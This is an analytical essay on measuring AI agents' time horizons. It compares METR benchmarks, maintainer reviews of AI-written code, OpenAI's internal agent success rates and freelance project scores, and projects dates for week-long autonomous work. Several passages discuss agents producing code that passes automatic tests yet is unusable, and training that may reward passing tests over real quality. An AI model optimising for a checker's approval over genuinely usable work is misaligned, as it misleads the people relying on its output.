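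The difficulty now lies in longer tasks. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 everyday and professional jobs that take people a median of 1.6 hours. Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per job, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark. In the 2025 comparison, METR had suspected that poor tools were holding agents back, since inaccurate clicks contributed to more than three quarters of the failures examined in the original OSWorld paper. According to *OSWorld2.0*, agents now lose track of constraints, overlook information that arrives partway through and guess when they should ask the user. Several of METR's messiness factors describe the same conditions.

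Better tools can still remove part of what looks like a weakness in a whole field, even without a better model. *StateAct* lets agents inspect a program's internal state before they rely on screenshots, which raised a fairly small model's score on the new benchmark from 7.6 to 43.2.

Many freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve drawing, video or sound, and none of these studies measures a horizon for such work. The 2025 figures for computer use give a sense of how much the type of work could matter. If GPT-5's horizon on visual work were also 40 to 100 times shorter than its 137 minutes on METR's tasks, its curve would predict a success rate of 0.6 to 1.2 percent on projects that take people 11.5 hours. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of the projects, which corresponds to a horizon about 26 times shorter.

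This factor of 26 is an estimate of GPT-5's realism penalty, which is how many times shorter an agent's horizon is on realistic work than on test tasks at the same success rate. The estimate can only be approximate, because longer projects in the index were not harder. Even so, a difference in field is large enough to explain most of the low scores of 2025, while the projects' extra messiness accounts for perhaps a factor of two.

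A field penalty can also shrink quickly if agents find a way to do the work by writing code. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes agents that create 3D content by writing programs for modelling software and game engines. These agents don't need to draw with a mouse, but they still have to notice when the finished object looks wrong.

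## What automatic scoring misses

METR's suite and most other benchmarks score work with short scripts, so they may pass work that nobody could use as delivered. A script can confirm that a function returns the right number, but it can't judge whether the code is clear enough for other people to maintain. Agents have the same problem when they check their own work. An agent that builds a 3D object by writing code can run the program to see whether it crashes, but that won't show whether a client would like the object.

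### Why test suites rely on programs

The main reason to score tasks automatically is the time human review would take. METR runs about six attempts at each of 228 tasks, or about 1,370 results per model. If three people each spent 11 minutes on every result, as evaluators do for the Remote Labor Index, judging one model would take about 750 hours of work. Software tests run quickly, can be reused for every later model and score the same work the same way each time, which human reviewers often don't.

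An automatically scored suite can include a task only if someone can write a program that recognises success. This excludes work such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The tasks that remain usually have a definite goal and fast feedback, which make them easier for the agent to do as well as easier to score.

Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried work. The choice of difficulty adds another bias. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. This probably favours the skills that are improving fastest.

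Choosing different tasks would not remove the whole problem, because code can pass every test and still be unusable. METR has twice compared automatic scores with human verdicts on the same code.

### The 18-task study

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three came from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' developers had already done the same tasks and written tests for them. Each task took them between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR ran the developers' tests on the agent's code without showing them to the agent. Its staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks to judge whether the project could accept the code without substantial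 extra work.

The agent passed the tests in 38 percent of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 solutions, four of which had passed every test, and found none usable as delivered. The table shows how common each type of fault was.

| Fault | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
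| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as long-winded or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of these faults, and three solutions had all five. Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them.

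One task was to write a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting emoji, some of which a computer stores as several characters. The agent's function passed 26 thorough tests and worked just like the human version. But it was longer than the human version, duplicated work done by an existing function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

METR told the agent to run any style checks the project used, but about three quarters of the solutions still had formatting or similar errors. METR did not mention the projects' documentation standards, so better instructions might have prevented some of the other faults.

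The agent's test score was close to what its horizon predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, which implies a 44 percent success rate on a 1.3-hour task if the success curve has the usual steepness. The developers knew the code, so an outsider would have needed longer than they did. This means the agent was at least as good at the core programming as METR's suite suggested, and it scored zero with the reviewers because they applied a higher standard than the tests.

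Many of the faults would have been fairly quick to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution usable. For solutions that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the developers had spent on a whole task. The two averages imply about 48 minutes for solutions that had failed.

On these figures, even a failed attempt would save someone half an hour. However, METR's staff describe the estimates as very rough, and they made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version. A developer without a finished version would also have to find the faults. The tasks came from a METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI, so checking the agent's code may use up the time it seems to save.

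The sample was also very small. If 20 percent of the agent's solutions were usable, a sample of 15 would still contain none about one time in 28. The evidence about code that passes its tests is weaker still, because it rests on four solutions. If half of all such code were usable, all four would still be rejected one time in 16. And both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules that many companies would not apply to their own software.

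### What maintainers accepted

METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, which covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

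The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 percent, which shows how much these decisions vary between reviewers and occasions. They accepted between a third and a half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. METR adjusts for the inconsistency by dividing acceptance rates by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

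Across all the issues, the models' adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes, so the true baseline could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 percent. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, but it is too small to account for the whole gap.

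Half is still much better than none, which was the earlier study's result. Newer models are one reason for the improvement, but the work was also easier. The human versions of these changes averaged 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study's 18 tasks. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in all four solutions that passed in the earlier study.

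To check whether the maintainers were rejecting good code over trivial points of style, METR had them rate how far each change had progressed towards being acceptable, and counted a rating above 80 percent as a success. About 85 percent of the human changes met this lower standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores. Many of the models' rejected changes therefore needed more than minor fixes. Some did not fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, and the tests had missed these faults.

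The comparison with people is unfair to the models in one important way. Human contributors usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it, and the 47 human changes were the final versions. The models had one attempt and no comments. METR therefore does not conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults. It suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to reach a finished change, including review and revision. The rejection rate measures unsupervised work and is weaker evidence of what an agent can do with an attentive reviewer.

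Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid code in only one. SWE-bench Verified had already been screened to remove many unfair tests, although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

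### The effect on horizons

METR also used the same data to estimate the five models' time horizons, judging success first by the tests and then by the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
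| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 to 7 |

The median ratio is about six. If horizons double every 131 days, a constant sixfold gap would delay agents by about 11 months. These ratios are less certain than the gap in acceptance rates. The issues in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extend the curves beyond most of the data to find where success would fall to half. METR also describes no adjustment in this calculation for maintainers who reject good human code, so the ratios may be too large.

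Between the first and last models in the table, the horizon grew about twelvefold when measured by automatic tests but only fourfold when measured by maintainers' decisions. METR warns against concluding that the gap is widening. Its confidence interval for the difference between the two doubling times includes zero, ranging from 158 months longer under maintainers' review to two months shorter.

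The acceptance rates are only slightly more informative. They rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR used only models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap between the two measures widened for Sphinx and pytest but narrowed for scikit-learn.

All five models were more than a year old by December 2026, and METR has not repeated the review with newer ones. The sixfold figure therefore applies to 2024 and 2025. It might be smaller now if developers have trained their models to follow a project's conventions, or larger if they have concentrated on passing tests.

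### Tasks that depend on judgment

Both studies covered small pieces of software whose main function a program could check. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks where even the main result is hard to check automatically. METR chose tasks relevant to automating AI research, since part of a researcher's value is deciding what is worth doing.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, so the designer gets no quick signal when a design is bad. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

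Accounts of the first task seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rated Opus 5.5's performance "borderline above the bar". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) helps to reconcile these reports by saying that no design was good enough for METR to use. A design can be just acceptable without being worth a research team's time to build, so the best model most likely reached the threshold of usefulness without producing a design METR wanted to adopt. Faisal's summary that no model cleared the bar is therefore too strong.

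A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" on the same kind of task. The number of designs METR would use was zero both times, so that count alone would not have shown the improvement. The automation rate on freelance projects can hide improvement in the same way.

However, two verbal ratings a year apart can't establish a growth rate. METR's update found that horizons on its main tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, but no comparable estimate exists for designing evaluations. Faisal notes that METR has few judgment tasks and that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them, but he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

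### Whether training explains the gap

The usual explanation for the gap is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program supplies the scores, developers can run a huge number of attempts cheaply, and the model improves at whatever the program measures. If the program runs software tests, training rewards working code but not clear documentation or reuse of existing functions. METR suggested in August 2025 that this might be why its agent did so much better on tests than in review.

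If the explanation is right, progress should have sped up mainly where programs can check the work. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that harder-to-verify tasks may not have seen the same speedup. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is incomplete because nobody has an equally good measure of progress on work that is hard to verify.

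The timing fits less well. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might raise METR's horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was just over two. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, but there was no sudden jump. Reinforcement learning may well have contributed to the faster growth, probably gradually.

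Agents' progress on easily checked tasks also seems to depend on whether they can perceive what they are working with and on what developers choose to train them to do. A program can tell whether an agent has changed the right setting on a computer, yet in 2025 agents were far worse at computer use than at software, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. It is also easy to tell whether an agent has made coffee, but METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for doing so in the real world at only about two minutes. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that a program can score, though it had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on work in that format, where models have no outside tools.

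METR's maintainer study allows a more direct test, because it shows which faults each generation of models had. If training improved only what tests measure, newer models should pass more tests without writing better code. The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 fits that prediction. Many solutions went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality. But the change from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, so quality can improve without a large rise in test scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

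The Remote Labor Index provides the strongest evidence against a sharp divide between work that a program can easily score and work that it can't. People judge the work in that index, and the best score still rose steeply during 2026. That rise would be hard to explain if training on checkable tasks improved models only at those tasks. Developers may also have trained their models directly on design and similar work, and they haven't published enough about their methods to separate the two effects. Either way, models have improved at work that a program can't easily score, but we can't tell from the maintainers' reviews or the judgment tasks whether they are improving at it as fast as at programming.

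Developers may be able to use AI models to judge work that no program can check. METR argues that if these judges score subjective tasks usefully, the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be a lasting barrier. Results so far are mixed. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was far too lenient. Training with that judge could reward agents for work that a client would reject.

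## Success rates on real work inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies give agents work they need done. Unlike METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index projects, these jobs were not chosen to test agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes how often agents succeed at the jobs its researchers give them, and OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 18, 2026) gives newer figures. The jobs are in AI research, and many involve programming, which agents do best.

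### How OpenAI counts successes

The September report covers most coding-agent use in OpenAI's research organisation, including use by people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier, itself an agent, judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them.

OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, so the figures probably favour work with a clear result, though less strongly than METR's tasks do. The classifier may also be too lenient, like the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, but it looks for evidence of what happened and doesn't have to inspect design files.

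Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the last six months of the data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so the claim could be true even if the success rate without help is low.

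### From 23 to 46 percent

The November figures count only successes without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method, so these figures aren't directly comparable with September's.

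Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So at a success rate of about one in four, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. This conclusion doesn't depend on a fitted curve, and chance is unlikely to explain it. In September OpenAI dropped any point on its success chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Even with only 50 independent sessions in each month, a rise from 23 to 46 percent would be about two and a half standard errors.

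A change in the kind of work is harder to rule out. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes these coding tasks as complex. Monitoring may also look harder than it is when difficulty is measured by how long a person takes, because someone who watches a training run for four hours spends much of that time waiting.

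Because success rates vary this widely, the average depends heavily on what people delegate. Suppose agents' success rates on inference code and monitoring had stayed the same all year. A team that delegated only inference code in March, and had shifted two fifths of its delegated work to monitoring by October, would still have seen its overall rate rise from 25 to about 47 percent. The example is extreme, but OpenAI's September data do show a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

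The success rates could also understate the agents' progress. OpenAI found that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. A researcher who trusts an agent more may give it vaguer three-hour tasks than before, which would lower the success rate. To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to test old and new models on the same sample of real tasks.

Even after the increase, high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output in the September data. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

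### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Three days after OpenAI's second report, Naam used its data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, benchmarks imply a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend predicted.

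Naam estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That makes OpenAI's 80-percent horizon about 12 minutes and Google's about nine.

Google's data come from the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from autumn 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that agents were automating some parts of AI research with people still involved, but that AI had not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. Both conclusions fit a horizon of a few minutes at 80 percent success. Google and OpenAI delegate different work to their agents, so the small difference between horizons of nine and 12 minutes doesn't show which company's agents are better.

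The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an estimate. METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability. A line relating ECI scores to the logarithms of METR's measured horizons, fitted on models that have both, can convert a newer model's score into an estimated horizon. Because the line predicts the logarithm of the horizon, an error of a few points in the score multiplies or divides the estimated horizon.

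METR's data allow a rough check of the 26.7 hours. The longest 80-percent horizon in the data available in October was 3.1 hours, for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview from April. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, that horizon would have reached about eight hours by September 1, less than a third of Naam's figure. Starting from the top of the confidence interval for Mythos Preview gives just under 18 hours. A sudden jump in ability over the summer could explain the difference, but the conversion may well overstate the horizons of the newest models.

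### Why so few tasks reach 80 percent

OpenAI's agents succeed almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours, but their 80-percent horizon is about 12 minutes. On METR's tasks, the 50-percent horizon is usually about five times the 80-percent horizon. The table below shows METR's success curve fitted to OpenAI's two length bands, using the geometric midpoint of each band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

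| Month (2026) | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50-percent horizon | Implied 80-percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes | 4 |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 8 |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and using his figure would make the ratio about 11. The 80-percent estimates are fragile because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. If the March curve had been as flat as the October one, the 80-percent horizon in March would have been only about three minutes.

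The most likely reason the curve is flat is that agents fail some tasks no matter how short they are. A researcher may ask for something impossible, such as a fix for a fault in another team's system, or may leave out a detail the agent needs. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, as METR did when it revised its suite.

A small share of impossible tasks can produce this pattern. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89 percent of the others to succeed on 80 percent overall. The 89-percent horizon is much shorter than the 80-percent one, so a fivefold gap between the 50- and 80-percent horizons becomes almost ninefold. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80 percent, however short the tasks are.

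Differences between kinds of work also make the overall success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Agents can fail at short pieces of inference code and still succeed at long monitoring jobs.

Neither explanation requires agents to have become less reliable. But a constant share of impossible tasks would keep the ratio between the two horizons constant, so it can't explain why the ratio seems to have doubled between March and October. A growing share could explain the doubling, and the share might well grow if researchers gave agents vaguer tasks as they came to trust them.

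### Objections to the 33-fold gap

Naam's essay considers the objections that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and that some tasks are impossible.

The objection to the index has some force, but there was a gap in March even without any conversion from ECI. METR directly measured GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from that month, and found a 50-percent horizon of 5.7 hours and an 80-percent horizon of 54 minutes. If GPT-5.4 was typical of the models OpenAI's researchers were using in March, benchmark horizons were about seven times the internal ones at 50 percent success and about four times at 80 percent. With the flatter March curve, the ratio at 80 percent would be about 16. The ratio in March was therefore probably well below 33.

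An increase in the ratio from between four and 16 in March to 33 in the autumn would support Naam's view that the gap is widening. But if the conversion overstates the horizons of OpenAI's recent models about threefold, as it may for the best models, the autumn ratio falls to roughly ten, which is within the range for March. The evidence that the gap has widened is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is large. Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only June to October, and over so short a period, a change in what researchers delegate could have slowed the growth of OpenAI's internal horizon.

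Anthropic's lead cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam compares each company's internal results with the estimated benchmark horizon of the corresponding model. The lead probably explains much of the difference between 33 and 133, because the ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's internal work with the best models from any company. That ratio therefore includes the gap between OpenAI and its strongest competitor as well as the gap between benchmarks and real work.

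Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable success rates. Anthropic does publish an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, the index rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26 percent is not comparable with OpenAI's 46 percent, because a task can count as led by Claude even if a person had to step in.

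The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious, because without a human comparison OpenAI's success rates are a poor measure of the agents' ability. A researcher who received the same requests, and could not ask what they meant, might also complete fewer than 80 percent. The maintainers in METR's review approved only 68 percent of previously accepted human code, so by that standard the human contributors had no 80-percent horizon either. A manager who needs four jobs in five finished without help should still use OpenAI's rates as they are.

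The 50-percent horizon is less sensitive to this problem, so it gives a fairer comparison. Naam's ratio of 33 and an internal 80-percent horizon of 12 minutes imply a benchmark 80-percent horizon of about 6.6 hours. METR's 50-percent horizons are usually five times as long as its 80-percent horizons. That ratio gives a benchmark 50-percent horizon of 33 hours, about 15 times the internal 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. On these figures, choosing the 80-percent level accounts for roughly half of the 33-fold gap. If the conversion from ECI overstates the benchmark horizon threefold, the gap at 50 percent is only about fivefold.

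The two sets of human times may not match either. METR times outsiders, while OpenAI estimates how long a human would take without specifying whether that person knows the system. If the human is a colleague who does, OpenAI's horizons will look shorter than METR's for the same ability. If outsiders need a fairly fixed amount of time to learn the code, the difference could matter much more for a 12-minute horizon than for a two-hour one.

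### Faster research with unreliable agents

Agents can still be valuable to a company when they fail half the tasks they attempt. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the survey is weaker evidence than a measured change in the pace of research.

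METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for such a change. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

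The central estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of ECI. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

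METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, METR had no control group, and other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

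Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

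Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. That description omits that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where agents already look strongest. The result therefore does not show that performance on messy projects is improving twice as fast.

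The evidence suggests that agents can speed up research long before they can be trusted with whole projects, although the success rates come from OpenAI and the evidence of a speedup comes from Anthropic. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task to an agent with a 46 percent chance of success, works on something else meanwhile, and redoes the task alone if the agent fails. If checking the result takes half an hour, the task takes an average of 2 hours 7 minutes of the researcher's time, almost 30 percent less than without the agent. Delegating saves time only if checking takes less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. With an 80 percent success rate, it would still save time if checking took two hours.

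## From the trends to dates

Agents can save a researcher time even if they fail half their tasks. Before a researcher can hand over whole projects, agents need a much longer horizon, and the trends give a rough idea of when they will have one. The date depends on how many more times the horizon must double and how long each doubling takes.

### Counting the doublings

Suppose the best agents have a 50-percent horizon of H on test tasks. Their 80-percent horizon on those tasks is H/R, where the reliability factor R is usually about five. Realistic work shortens this further by the realism penalty M, to H/(R × M). Before agents can complete 80 percent of realistic projects of length L, H must therefore grow to L × R × M. The number of doublings this takes is

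log2(L × R × M / H)

and the delay is that number multiplied by the doubling time.

For a project that would take a freelancer a 40-hour week, agents need a 50-percent horizon of 200 hours on test tasks if the project is as tidy as those tasks, which means M is 1. They need 800 hours if M is 4, and 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, if M is 30. The strongest model of April 2026 had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so 16 is a reasonable starting value for H. From there, the horizon must double 3.6 times if M is 1, 5.6 times if M is 4 and 8.6 times if M is 30.

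A penalty of 4 is moderate, between the two- to threefold penalty one forecaster estimated for jobs inside AI companies and the sixfold penalty from METR's study of code reviews. A penalty of 30 is close to GPT-5's penalty on freelance projects in 2025 and to the 33-fold gap Naam calculated for OpenAI's internal work. The table shows when agents would complete 80 percent of 40-hour projects, counting from mid-April 2026.

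| Doubling time | M = 1 | M = 4 | M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (average from 2019 to early 2025) | May 2028 | July 2029 | April 2031 |
| 4.3 months (METR's January 2026 estimate for growth since 2023) | August 2027 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| 3.6 months (METR's November 2026 update) | May 2027 | December 2027 | November 2028 |

The dates span four years, but because the formula uses a logarithm, getting any of the four quantities wrong by a factor of two moves a date by only one doubling time, or 3.6 to seven months. For example, an 80-hour project would become feasible one doubling time after a 40-hour one. A client who wants 95 percent reliability needs R to be about 30 instead of five, which adds nine to 18 months.

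The starting horizon is one of the less certain inputs. If the true figure in April was 60 hours, which METR could not rule out with its tasks, every date in the table would be seven to 13 months earlier. The newest estimate, Naam's 26.7 hours for September 1, 2026, hardly changes the results. With M at 4, it gives February 2028, June 2028 or July 2029, depending on the doubling time, all within two months of the dates in the table.

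### Why separate penalties cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the penalties for messiness, missing context and human scoring seems to overestimate M. If they are roughly two, 12 and six, their product is 144. But when agents did real work at OpenAI, which involves all three difficulties at once, their 50-percent horizon was only about five to 15 times shorter than on test tasks.

It is too large because it counts the same difficulty more than once. A maintainer may reject an agent's code because it ignores a convention that only the project's regular contributors know. That rejection counts towards the scoring penalty, but missing context caused it. METR's messiness factors include unstated requirements and having no ready way to check an answer, and both also make human judges reject work that passes a test. Project length can also overlap with context. If L is the time an outsider would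 need, it already includes the hours spent learning the context, so a separate penalty for context would count those hours twice.

M is therefore most trustworthy when it comes from a direct comparison between tests and the kind of work in question. The right value for R, the reliability factor, depends on the success rate used in that comparison. In OpenAI's October figures, the 50-percent horizon was about eight times the 80-percent horizon, compared with five times on METR's tasks. If M is measured at 50 percent success, R should be eight, which delays the date by another two to five months. If M is measured at 80 percent, as Naam's is, it already includes the difference and R should stay at five.

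The formula also gives no valid date if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible as written.

### When the penalty changes over time

The table assumes that M stays the same, so that horizons on realistic work double as fast as horizons on test tasks. Suppose instead that the test horizon doubles every D months and the penalty doubles every G months. Each month, the realistic horizon then gains 1/D − 1/G doublings, and the delay is

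log2(L × R × M / H) / (1/D − 1/G)

where M is the penalty at the start. If G equals D, the two effects cancel and the realistic horizon never grows. The next table applies this to the 40-hour project, with a penalty of 4 in April 2026 and a test horizon that doubles every 4.3 months.

| Change in the penalty | Doubling time on realistic work | Date | Penalty at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 12 months | 3.2 months | October 2027 | 1.4 |
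| Stays the same | 4.3 months | April 2028 | 4 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 5.2 months | October 2028 | 9 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 6.7 months | June 2029 | 36 |
| Doubles every 9 months | 8.2 months | March 2030 | 143 |

A penalty that grows slowly delays the projected date by about six months, which is less than the uncertainty in the date that comes from the starting horizon. A penalty that doubles every nine months delays it by almost two years, and the delay grows with the length of the project.

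The pessimistic end of the range comes from METR's study of code reviews. The estimated gap grew from about twofold to sixfold in 15 months, or one doubling every nine months, but the data were too uncertain to confirm that it was widening.

OpenAI's internal results suggest slower growth in the penalty. Its success rates imply a 50-percent horizon that doubled about every five months between March and October 2026. If test horizons doubled every 3.6 to 4.3 months over the same period, the penalty doubled every 12 to 29 months. It may have grown more slowly still if researchers had begun to delegate vaguer work.

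Up to May 2025, agents improved as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. This supports a constant penalty for messiness, but only when the messiness is mild. Scores on freelance projects are a better guide for work that people have to judge.

### The horizon implied by project scores

METR's success curve can turn a score on the Remote Labor Index into a horizon. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, an agent fails 39 times for each success. With the usual steepness (β = 0.86), the projects must be about 71 times (39^(1/0.86)) as long as the agent's horizon. If every project took 25 hours, a little less than the true mean, the horizon would be 21 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for later scores.

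| Date | Best automation rate | Implied 50-percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 21 minutes |
| February 2026 | 4.2% | 39 minutes |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 3.6 hours |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 17 hours |

The implied horizon doubled 5.6 times in 13 months, or once every 2.3 months. In that time, test horizons would have doubled only three or four times, even at METR's recent rates. At face value, then, the realism penalty for freelance projects was shrinking.

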